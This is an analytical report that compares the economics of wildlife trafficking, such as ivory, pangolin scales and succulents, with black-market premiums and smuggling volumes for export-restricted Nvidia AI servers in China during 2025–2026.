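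For rare species, a higher price may not bring more animals to market. Krishna and colleagues combined their household survey with records of about 38,000 bird sales in Jambi. When the price of an abundant species rose, more of those birds arrived about two months later. Arrivals of rare species did not change with price. Trappers might have ignored the higher prices, or they might have tried harder and found fewer birds. A count of birds in shops can't distinguish these cases. Habitat loss could also have contributed to the shortage.

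### How much of the price reaches the poacher?

Midgette and Gore divided illegal wildlife goods into three categories by how long they last and what people use them for. Durable luxuries, such as ivory carvings and trophy heads, can serve as status symbols or investments. Nondurable goods, such as pangolin scales and bear bile, are used as food or medicine. Perishable goods include live pets, ornamental plants and bushmeat.

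How long a product keeps affects who controls its trade. Traffickers can store tusks and wait for a better price, which favours a few large, patient ones, but they have to sell a shipment of dying parrots quickly. Pangolin scales dry out but last fairly well, and a few buyers purchase them from many hunters with little bargaining power. Succulents, fleshy plants popular with collectors, rot easily, and many small sellers compete to ship them by post or courier.

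| | Ivory | Pangolin scales | Succulents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category** | Durable luxury | Nondurable food or medicine | Live or perishable |
| **Paid to the poacher** | About $52 per kg in 2018 | $5–10 per kg | Very little |
| **Price in the final market** | About $4,500 per kg | $450–1,400 per kg | $7–12 for threatened South African species |
| **Structure of the trade** | A few trafficking syndicates | A few buyers, many hunters | Many small sellers |

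On these figures, poachers get around 1% of the retail price of ivory. That share is rough because Midgette and Gore estimated the $4,500 retail price by adding what they called an arbitrary 200% mark-up to the wholesale price. A comparison with the wholesale price is firmer. In 2014, Kenyan poachers received about 7% of the Chinese wholesale price of $2,572.

Midgette and Gore argued that poachers' small share of the retail price weakens the connection between consumers and poachers. Traffickers could pay poachers several times as much without raising the retail price much, so programmes that offer poachers better-paid work may struggle to compete. Poachers might also not notice moderate changes in demand, because the people who buy from them know far more about the market. Midgette and Gore acknowledged that this was speculative.

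Ivory data suggest that price changes in China do reach African sellers. Do and colleagues found that a 10% change in the Chinese price came with a change of about 9% to 10% in African prices. This can happen even if poachers receive a tiny share of the final price, since a buyer in China might pay $450 more per kilogram while the poacher gets $5 more. Midgette and Gore also gathered prices that fit this pattern. Chinese wholesale prices fell by 61% between 2014 and 2017, and the price paid to Kenyan poachers fell by 73% between 2014 and 2018.

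Pangolins are a better example of a weak connection, since meat sales give hunters a reason to catch them whatever the scales fetch.

### Accelerating demand for exclusive assets

Midgette and Gore called their version of the loop "accelerating demand for novel or exclusive assets", or AD NOXA. Demand for some quality of a protected species leads people to take more of the species, and its population falls. Owning the product then becomes a stronger sign of exclusivity, which increases demand again. In an ordinary market, a higher price would put off enough buyers to bring demand back down to match supply. Under AD NOXA, scarcity raises the price and also makes people want the product more.

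The idea is close to the anthropogenic Allee effect but emphasizes buyers instead of the cost of hunting. Midgette and Gore's article is a review that proposes a mechanism without a dataset to support it. They offered no equation for the cost of hunting, no threshold population and no estimate of how much demand grows as a species declines. They described the loop as hypothesized and the patterns that fit it as correlations, although their summary table lists scarcity as increasing the appeal of all three goods.

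In one of those patterns, the price of pangolin scales appears to have risen quickly for a time after pangolins moved to Appendix I. A new listing advertises that a species is rare, but it also cuts off legal supply, which would raise the price anyway. Courchamp and colleagues had looked for a similar reaction in 89 species that made the same move and had some recorded illegal trade. Illegal trade peaked within about a year of the change in 23 of them and showed no marked peak in the other 66. Traders usually know about a proposed listing months in advance, so some peaks may come from stockpiling before the rules tighten.

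For succulents, Midgette and Gore reported that critically endangered species cost three to five times as much as less threatened ones. Many succulents grow slowly and live in only a few places, which makes them expensive to supply. High prices could also be a cause of rarity, since collectors may pay a lot for a plant with an unusual shape and so make it rare. The experiments with labels avoid that problem, but they take place outside a market.

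In the last pattern, ivory prices and poaching rose after CITES allowed a one-time sale of stockpiled ivory in 2008. Midgette and Gore found this case the most provocative because the sale was meant to satisfy demand. But buyers in China were also getting richer at the time, and a legal sale may have made ivory seem more acceptable, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

Ivory's longer price history is a problem for any theory that price depends mainly on the number of elephants. Do and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted price in China rose by about 5% a year from 1970 to 1992 and again from 1993 to 2014. Elephant numbers fell over much of this time, but the price could have climbed steadily even if no buyer valued rarity, because traders who store ivory need its price to keep rising to make up for the interest they forgo and the risk of seizure.

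Between those two periods, the price in China fell by about 73% in a single year, which Do and colleagues attributed to the international trade ban taking effect. After 2014 it fell again, by more than half. Elephants did not suddenly become common either time. Midgette and Gore attributed the later fall to consumers losing interest in ivory, which explains it much better than a change in rarity does.

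### Which goods fit the spiral best?

Goods for collectors are the most convincing candidates. A collector usually wants a particular species, knows its name and can look up how rare it is. Courchamp and colleagues reported that after scientists identified a turtle from the small Indonesian island of Roti as a separate species, pet dealers began to treat it as a rarity, prices abroad reached $1,500 to $2,000, and hunters nearly wiped it out in the wild. A few determined buyers can be enough to threaten a species that lives in only one small place.

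South African succulents share some of these features. Threatened species sold for $1.25 to $2.50 in figures published in 1998 and for $7 to $12 in 2023. Seizures grew from 58,779 plants in 2019 to more than 1.1 million in 2023. Midgette and Gore also noted that police have caught poachers carrying research articles and databases that give the locations of rare plants. This information makes the last specimens easier to find. But a trade in more than a million plants at about $10 each looks more like a mass fashion than a market for exclusive luxuries. Most of the growth could come from new buyers who simply like succulents.

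The link between rarity and price is fairly strong for hunting trophies, but licensing can stop a higher price from leading to more killing. The evidence from rhino horn is uncertain because past buyers and potential buyers seem to want different things. Pangolins are a poor fit because of the meat trade. The best evidence that poachers respond to price comes from ivory, but its price has followed demand more closely than it has followed the number of elephants.

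A population can collapse without rarity value. Do and colleagues contrasted elephants with the North American bison of the 19th century. Demand for bison hides soared, but the price barely moved because hunters could supply so many. They slaughtered the herds without the incentive of a rising price. Elephant poachers responded more slowly, which may have helped elephants avoid the same fate.

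## How large are the premiums on restricted AI chips, and what causes them?

American companies legally buy the same servers that Chinese companies buy from smugglers, so comparing the two prices gives the premium. For the best-documented server, the premium grew from between 17% and 46% in late 2025 to more than 400% one year later. Wildlife researchers can rarely say how much of a tusk's price comes from the ban on selling it, because they have no comparable legal market.

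### The price of one server

Nvidia's B300 server contains eight B300 chips, which are among the most powerful available for running AI models. Nvidia and its partners began shipping it in September 2025, and US rules bar its sale to China. It cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 7 million by the end of April 2026, according to Pan, Mo and Chen's Reuters report, *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (2026). By June, Chinese traders were quoting prices of more than 8 million yuan to the Financial Times, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

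The Washington Post then found the servers on sale in Shenzhen in November for $3 million to $3.4 million, up from $2 million two months earlier (Shalev, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*). In between, on 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million. The "rack" is probably the same eight-chip server, since its price falls between the Post's earlier and later figures.

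Sources disagree about the American price. Pan and colleagues put it at about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April. The Financial Times gave about $400,000 in June for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server. In November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Post it was $500,000 to $600,000. Differences in memory, networking and support contracts might explain the gap. One column of the table calculates the premium using $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 afterwards, and the other uses $400,000 throughout.

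| Date | Price in China | Premium over $500,000–550,000 | Premium over $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.59 million) | 17% | 46% |
| End of April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | 86% | 156% |
| June 2026 | 8 million yuan ($1.17 million) | 113% | 193% |
| Late September 2026 | $2 million | 264% | 400% |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 409% | 600% |
| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | 445–518% | 650–750% |

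The yuan prices are converted at 6.83 to the dollar, the rate Reuters used in April. At that rate, the late November price is between 20 and 23 million yuan.

The choice of American price matters most at the start, when it makes the difference between a modest premium for Chinese buyers and one of nearly 50%. By late November it hardly matters, because even comparing the lowest Shenzhen price with the top of Chan's range gives a premium of 400%.

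Nearly all these prices are quotes from traders and other industry sources, not records of completed sales. A dealer at a market stall may ask more than a distributor who sells fifty servers to a data centre, and both may want reporters to publish high prices. The trend is more reliable than any single price because each news organisation compared its own earlier and later figures. Reuters found that prices rose 75% in about five months, the Financial Times found that they doubled in six months, and the Post found that they rose 50% to 70% in two months.

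Smuggled servers are also worth less to their owners than legal ones, even when buyers pay six times the American price. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for smuggled servers.

### Older and weaker chips

In December 2025, the US government agreed to let China buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip. In January 2026, an H200 server with eight chips cost about $330,000 on the black market, 50% above Nvidia's implied list price for China of $220,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. The 50% isn't strictly comparable with the table, because an American buyer may have paid more or less than Nvidia's Chinese list price.

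Prices for still older hardware rose faster than the price of the flagship B300 server, which doubled. Servers built around the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, tripled in price, from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026, according to the Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with AI start-ups, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026, or 2.6 times its earlier price.

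A100s were far more expensive in 2023, when two vendors in Shenzhen offered small numbers of them for $20,000 each, about double the usual price, according to TechSpot. Eight would have cost $160,000 without the rest of the server. The servers in the 2026 report, which may also have held eight, cost about $29,000 each in late 2025 and $88,000 after the price tripled.

### When the premium disappeared

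Restricted chips have not always cost more in China. In October 2023, as the United States was tightening its controls, buyers with bags of cash bought out Taiwanese shops' stocks of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards. One shop owner in the Financial Times' *Nvidia chip prices soar in Asia* thought the cards could sell for three times the price in China. But in 2024, a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Renting these banned chips was therefore about 40% cheaper in China.

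American rules were stricter in 2024 than in early 2023, when the A100 sold for double its usual price. Tom's Hardware attributes the later discount to abundant smuggled supply, but cheap electricity or weak demand could also have contributed. The discount was also on rental prices, which can differ from purchase prices. In mid-2025 the black market still seemed well stocked. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* described the B200, another banned chip, as the most sought-after and the most widely available.

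The premium therefore depends on how many chips get through and how many people want them, rather than on the ban alone. Chip smugglers seem to have kept up with demand almost as well as the bison hunters did until late 2025, when that changed.

### Why prices rose in 2026

Several causes arrived within a few months of each other, so nobody can assign each one an exact share.

The easiest cause to measure is the worldwide rise in prices. The American price of a B300 server rose 10% between late 2025 and April 2026. A proportional rise in China would have taken the price from 4 million yuan to 4.4 million, so higher American prices would account for 0.4 million of the 3 million yuan increase.

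But American purchase prices understate how tight the legal market became. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hourly rent for one B300 chip rose 70%, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. Sellers raised the price of the server much less, so customers have to queue, and new orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. A buyer with enough money can skip the queue in Shenzhen, and some of the premium pays for that. If the American price had risen as much as rents had by late November, the server would cost about $790,000 and the premium would be 280% to 330% instead of 445% to 518%. A worldwide shortage can therefore explain only part of the premium.

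Smuggling also became harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington tightened enforcement at the end of 2025. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, and Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. All four sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues linked the sharpest price rise to this pressure on the grey market.

A crackdown can raise the price by making each shipment riskier or by reducing the number of shipments. The extra money is risk compensation in the first case and scarcity rent in the second. A simple calculation suggests that risk can't explain the whole premium. If a smuggler pays the American price *c* for each server and loses a share *s* of them to seizures, he has to charge *c*/(1 − *s*) to break even. The late 2025 price would cover the loss of about one server in seven. The April price would cover the loss of nearly half, and $3.2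 million, the middle of the late November range, would cover the loss of five in six. There are no reports of customs officers catching anything like that many. Smugglers also have to cover bribes, freight and middlemen, and will want compensation for the risk of prison, so the size of the scarcity rent can't be calculated this way, but it is probably a large part of the premium.

Beijing closed off a different source of chips, the H200s that the US government had approved for export. Chinese customs officers held them at the border, and Beijing told companies to pause their orders. In June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had still not allowed domestic AI companies to buy them. The H200's January premium is the best evidence that this freeze raised prices by itself, because it appeared two months before the Supermicro charges and applied to a chip that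 Washington was willing to let China buy. Companies that can't get an H200 may try to buy a B300 instead, and Pan and colleagues named the uncertainty over the H200 as one reason for the B300's price in April.

Prices did not fall when Nvidia's first H200s reached China later in the year. The chips had arrived by late August but made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). A month later, the B300 server cost about $2 million. The shipments may have been too small to lower prices.

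Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies needed much more computing power. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, had risen by as much as six or seven times from December 2025 to February and March 2026. Many of these companies could earn money immediately from any extra chip, so they would be willing to pay more for one. The Morgan Stanley figures come from Pan and colleagues.

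Demand and enforcement probably reinforced each other's effect on the premium. Strong demand had little effect while smugglers could easily bring in more servers, and a crackdown in a weak market might have left traders with unsold stock. The price multiplied when buyers wanted more servers and traders had trouble getting them.

### A glut of chips and record prices

The US rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. Less than a week later, the news channel CNBC reported that an unusually large number of Nvidia chips were for sale, including thousands of B300s. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports what CNBC's three sources said. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the rule as its reason for selling. The other two said the chips had been intended for data centres that rent computing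 power to Chinese companies.

The Washington Post published its record Shenzhen prices on the same day. The reports are compatible because the flood of chips was outside China and the record prices were inside it. Data centres outside China had bought or ordered chips for Chinese customers they could no longer count on serving. They began to sell the chips or look for other tenants, and the hourly rent for a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19. Chinese companies that could no longer rent abroad still needed computing, and some would presumably try to buy smuggled servers. The rule should therefore widen the premium by lowering prices outside China and raising them inside.

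Nvidia may have strengthened the effect by temporarily suspending shipments to partners in Southeast Asia, which Yicai Global reported in *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The suspension leaves fewer new servers in the region for smugglers to divert.

But the rule can't have caused most of the year's increase. A week before the US government announced the rule, a B300 server already cost $2.8 million. Between 79% and 92% of the rise since late 2025 had happened by then, depending on which late November price we use. Some of the earlier rise could reflect a similar squeeze, because Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to get at least 51% of their business from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, and Downing both reported this in early November. Traders may also have guessed that a rule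 was coming.

The evidence for the glut is thin, and both sources benefit from attention to resale. Duhamel runs a marketplace for this kind of hardware, and the rental figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Even after the 7% fall, rents are 58% higher than a year earlier, so the surplus is modest and local, and chips are still scarce worldwide. If the unwanted B300s start being smuggled into China, the Shenzhen price should fall in the following months.

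### Do buyers pay for exclusivity or for computing?

So far, the chip market supports the first step in the wildlife argument, that scarcity raises the price. But an ordinary shortage would also raise the price, even if buyers placed no value on rarity itself.

Chinese chip buyers probably want computing power rather than rarity, and they turned to lesser chips when the best ones became too expensive. A collector who wants the rare turtle from Roti, by contrast, won't be satisfied with three common ones. Chinese demand has spread to almost anything that can run a model, including gaming chips that technicians modify for AI work, according to Tom's Hardware, and the price of ageing A100s has risen faster than the price of the newest server. If buyers were after prestige, a shortage of B300s should have widened the price gap between the B300 and other chips.

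The long fall in the A100's price is also hard to reconcile with rarity value, because collectors don't usually lose interest in a rare item when a more useful one appears. The chip remained restricted in China throughout, yet by late 2025 it cost a fraction of what Shenzhen vendors had asked in 2023. Newer chips did the same work better, and buyers lost interest in the A100 until they ran short of alternatives.

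Buyers also have good reason to hide what they own. Pan and colleagues reported that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions. A Veblen good confers status only if other people can see it, so a server kept off its owner's balance sheet can impress very few people.

Rents are a more direct test, because a tenant gets the computing without owning the chip. If customers only wanted computing, a shortage should raise rents as well as purchase prices, and both rose. Rents were lower in China than in America in 2024, but a Financial Times survey in June 2026 found that they matched or exceeded American ones. Pan and colleagues also found that companies unable to afford a B300 server were looking into renting one for as much as 190,000 yuan a month.

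In June, however, the premium on buying a B300 server was at least 113%, while the premium on renting seems to have been much smaller. At the April prices, a buyer would need about 37 months of rent to recover the cost of a server, not counting electricity. An American owner could recover $550,000 in about 13 months at November's hourly rate. The comparison is rough because a one-year contract usually costs less per hour than a short rental, but the difference is large.

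Buyers must therefore have been paying for something besides the current value of computing. Exclusivity is one possible explanation. A simpler one is that Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad at world prices, which limited what rental companies in China could charge, but didn't trust that access to last. A company that expected to lose it would pay extra for a server in its own building. The November rule showed that this fear was reasonable. Some traders may also have bought servers to resell at a higher price, as ivory dealers do with tusks, although a chip loses value when a better one comes out.

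The late November prices are harder to justify this way. Eight B300s rented around the clock at $7.19 an hour would bring in about $504,000 a year, so a server that cost $3 million to $3.4 million would take about six to seven years to pay for itself. A buyer might accept that if rents inside China had risen far above the world price, or if the company would lose its place in the market without the chips. Data on rents inside China after the rule took effect would help explain the prices. If rents stayed near $7 an hour, the most likely explanation is that few servers actually sell at the prices dealers quoted to the Post.

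## Does a higher premium mean more chips are diverted?

A higher premium makes smuggling more profitable, but it doesn't necessarily mean that smugglers are delivering more chips. The price in China can rise because buyers want more servers, in which case deliveries go up, or because smugglers can find fewer servers, in which case deliveries go down.

Suppose smugglers deliver 100 servers a month and sell them for $600,000 each. For every $100,000 the price rises, smugglers deliver 10 more servers a month and buyers want 10 fewer. Then a new AI product becomes popular, and buyers want 80 more servers a month than before at any given price. The price has to rise by $400,000 to balance the market, because smugglers then deliver 40 more servers and buyers want 40 fewer than they would have at the old price. Smugglers now deliver 140 servers a month at $1 million each.

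Now suppose demand stays the same, but police break up a large smuggling ring and the remaining smugglers can find 80 fewer servers at any given price. The price again rises by $400,000, but only 60 servers arrive. If both changes happened at half strength, the price would still reach $1 million and deliveries would stay at 100.

If the same server costs $500,000 in the United States, the premium rises from 20% to 100% in all three cases. In 2026, demand and enforcement both increased, so we can't infer from the rise in the B300's price whether the number of smuggled chips rose or fell.

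The wildlife argument holds that a higher price draws more poaching when nothing else changes. The smugglers in the example always respond this way, supplying 10 more servers for each extra $100,000. A fall in deliveries after a crackdown therefore doesn't show that smugglers ignore the price.

### Spending can rise while deliveries fall

In the crackdown example, buyers spend $60 million a month both before and after, because the higher price exactly offsets the drop in the number of servers they buy. If they had been less willing to go without servers, they would have spent more. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) worked out the general rule in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, using drugs as their main example.

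They assume that many sellers compete, so the price equals the cost of supplying the good, including the confiscations and punishment that sellers should expect. Enforcement raises this cost, and for small changes

% change in spending = (1 + ε) × % change in cost

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, which is negative because people buy less when the price rises. If ε is −0.5, a 10% increase in cost reduces the quantity sold by about 5% and raises spending by about 5%. If ε is −1.5, the same increase reduces the quantity by 15% and spending by 5%.

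The difference grows with larger price changes. Suppose a crackdown doubles the price of the $600,000 server. With an elasticity of −0.5, buyers purchase 71 servers instead of 100 but spend $85 million instead of $60 million. With an elasticity of −1.5, they purchase 35 servers and spend $42 million. So if a report finds that the black market has grown in dollars, fewer chips may still be getting through.

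Sellers in this model make no profit on average, so the extra money covers bribes, front companies, lost goods and punishment. Becker and colleagues concluded that when demand is inelastic (ε between 0 and −1), tougher enforcement draws more resources into the illegal trade even as it reduces consumption. Sellers who avoid capture also earn more, because the price has risen to cover the punishment of those who are caught.

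Estimates for drugs centre on an elasticity of about −0.5, but Becker and colleagues considered none of them reliable, because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. Data on smuggled chips are scarce too. Demand for these chips probably depends on the alternatives Chinese companies have. When companies could legally rent B300s in Malaysia, a higher price in Shenzhen would have led some of them to rent instead of buy. The US rule of November 2026 removed much of that option, and Beijing has kept most H200s out of China. Both measures should make demand for smuggled servers less elastic. If so, further crackdowns would raise spending more and reduce volume less. This is an inference from the drug model, and nobody has tested it with data on chips.

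### How many servers can a smuggler afford to lose?

The break-even price *P* in the previous section was *c*/(1 − *s*), where *c* is what a smuggler pays for each server and *s* is the share of servers he loses. This formula left out every other cost.

The version by Becker and colleagues also includes *A*, the money spent on avoiding capture, and *F*, the penalty for each unit seized:

*P* = (*c* + *A* + *sF*) / (1 − *s*)

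A recent fine gives a rough idea of how large *F* could be. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods. The table shows the share of servers a smuggler could lose before the trade became unprofitable. Its last column assumes a fine of twice the server's value for every server seized, and sets *A* to zero.

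| Date | American price | Price in China | Break-even loss without a fine | Break-even loss with a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $586,000 | 15% | 5% |
| End of April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 45% | 21% |
| Late November 2026 | $550,000 | $3.2 million | 83% | 62% |

Profits were thin in late 2025. Spending $50,000 per server on freight, bribes and front companies would have cut the break-even loss from 15% to 6%, even without a fine. A smuggler who could buy at the lower American price of $400,000 would have had a break-even loss of 32% without a fine and 13% with one. By late November 2026, these details made little difference.

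Known seizures are tiny by comparison. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 72 server units there in June 2026, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million) and declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another falsely labelled shipment in October. Together, the two shipments were worth about 0.2% of the $11 billion or more in suspicious server trade that one research firm found for 2026. Customs officers have surely made other seizures, but they would need to make hundreds of times as many as these two to make smuggling a B300 unprofitable at November prices.

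The formula assumes that only smugglers who lose their goods are punished, but American prosecutors often bring charges after the chips have arrived. Suppose a quarter of all smuggled servers led to a fine of twice their value. The expected fine would be half the purchase price, or $250,000 per server in late 2025. That is more than the $86,000 gap between the two prices, so smuggling would have lost money. Smugglers carried on, which suggests that they expected to pay far less. Many brokers live where American courts can't easily reach them, and some who are caught could never pay such a fine. Prison may worry them more, but it is hard to express as a cost per server. For someone who would pay $10 million to avoid prison, a sentence costs the equivalent of $1 million per server if the scheme moves 10 servers and $100,000 if it moves 100.

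Gerut reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for semiconductor technology that reached China. Most of this came from Applied Materials and from Cadence, whose employees had passed chip-design technology to a Chinese university. Punishment for smuggling finished AI chips has been much smaller so far, though most investigations take years.

Many attempts fail before a smuggler has bought anything. US prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and that 600 of the servers contained restricted chips. One company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. The buyers lost time but no servers, so these failures don't count as losses in the break-even formula. A smuggler who would make $2 million on every server can't deliver one if nobody will sell to him. This may be why the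 premium can stay so far above the level needed to cover the risk of seizure. If suppliers' refusals are the main obstacle, a higher premium may lead to few extra chips being diverted.

### How many chips reach China?

Epoch AI built its estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 from two separate calculations, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China.

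To estimate diversion, researchers listed the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing. The list contains about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nine tenths of that computing capacity. The researchers then lowered the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

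The second adjustment, for the detection rate, has the greatest effect. If 140,000 H100-equivalents from known cases reached China, a detection rate of 25% would imply a total of 560,000, while 10% would imply 1.4 million and 80% would imply 175,000. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, partly because investigators detect roughly 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Its median estimate of diversion is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

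The resale calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters had counted them. A typical dealer might sell 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI increased the total because it thought about 18% of smuggled chips bypass dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the range is 230,000 to 2.3 million. Some of these chips may leave China again. Stan reports that one Shenzhen vendor also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians.

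The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion figure more weight. Both calculations allow a small chance of very high totals, so averaging random draws from the two raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two calculations have different causes, but some of the same servers may appear in both.

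Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, used their figure to project volumes for 2025. The two estimates total 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumed that more of the chips were recent models. The closeness of the three results is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI based its resale calculation on the CNAS method.

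Later evidence suggests larger volumes in one case and less smuggling in another. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion. The report relied on two people who know her, and some of those chips may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Grunewald also notes that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of the 50,000 chips it could not find when it audited Megaspeed. Epoch AI had allowed for anything from none to all of those chips reaching China. If Nvidia is right, one of the two largest entries on the diversion list may contain little smuggling.

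*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they need, had ended up in China. This excludes models that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt each. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the figure falls to 750,000. Both numbers are well above the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimated through 2025, although the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026.

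Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on informants. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the gap as possible evidence of smuggling. In the Supermicro case, buyers paid $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 each. At that price, the central estimate of 660,000 would be worth about $12 billion, so smuggling through Malaysia could account for roughly a quarter of the total.

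Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found a much bigger discrepancy. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending there. Some mismatch is normal, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the average value of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia jumped in 2026 to between $350,000 and $450,000, about the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 and think an even larger flow comes through re-exports from the United States.

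Nvidia dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips could be a small share of Nvidia's sales and still be a large share of China's supply. By Epoch AI's central estimate, they made up about 3% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 but a third of China's.

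### Setting prices beside volumes

The table matches the available premiums with estimates of volume. The two columns rarely cover the same chips or exactly the same months.

| Period | Premium | Smuggled volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 100% on A100s from two vendors | Relatively low, according to CNAS |
| 2024 | 28% and about 106% in two large deals | 103,000 H100-equivalents (CNAS) or 159,000 (Epoch AI) |
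| April–July 2025 | No comparable figure | At least $1 billion, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents |
| All of 2025 | 17–46% on B300 servers late in the year | 312,000 H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk) or 480,000 (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | From 86% in April to 445–518% in late November | At least $11 billion of suspicious server trade |

The 2024 premiums come from brokers' deals that Epoch AI collected. One broker sold 4,800 chips for $230 million that would normally have cost $180 million, and another sold about 2,000 for $103 million that would have cost roughly $50 million. In a third deal, reported by The Information, 300 eight-chip servers sold for $120 million. The selling prices were similar, at $48,000 to $52,000 per chip. The premiums differed mainly because the estimated legal prices differed, so even a real transaction gives only an approximate premium.

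From 2023 to 2025, smuggling grew while premiums appear to have fallen. If the premium were the main driver of volume, we would expect smuggling to have fallen too. The pattern fits a market in which smugglers found more chips to divert. Taiwan's monthly exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Many of those machines went to legitimate data centres, but the number of smuggled chips could have multiplied even if smugglers took the same small share of shipments and ignored the price.

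The H20 ban of April 2025 came closer to an experiment. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of these weaker chips by then. Losing this legal supply should have raised demand for smuggled chips, and the Financial Times found that sellers shipped at least $1 billion of them into China over the next three months. No similar count exists for the three months before, so we don't know whether smuggling increased. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling averaged 120,000 H100-equivalents per quarter in 2025, nearly three times what the newspaper found during the ban. The newspaper's figure was a minimum, so this doesn't mean that smuggling fell. When Washington said in July that it would allow H20 sales again, demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken, which is some evidence that Chinese buyers treat legal and smuggled chips as substitutes.

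Prices and volumes may both have risen in 2026, depending on how we count chips. If the whole $11 billion paid for eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it bought 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. That is fewer than Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips for 2025. But a Blackwell chip, such as the B200 or B300, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the same servers would hold 550,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 480,000 in 2025. Chips re-exported from the United States could raise both 2026 figures, while ordinary servers in the customs data would lower them.

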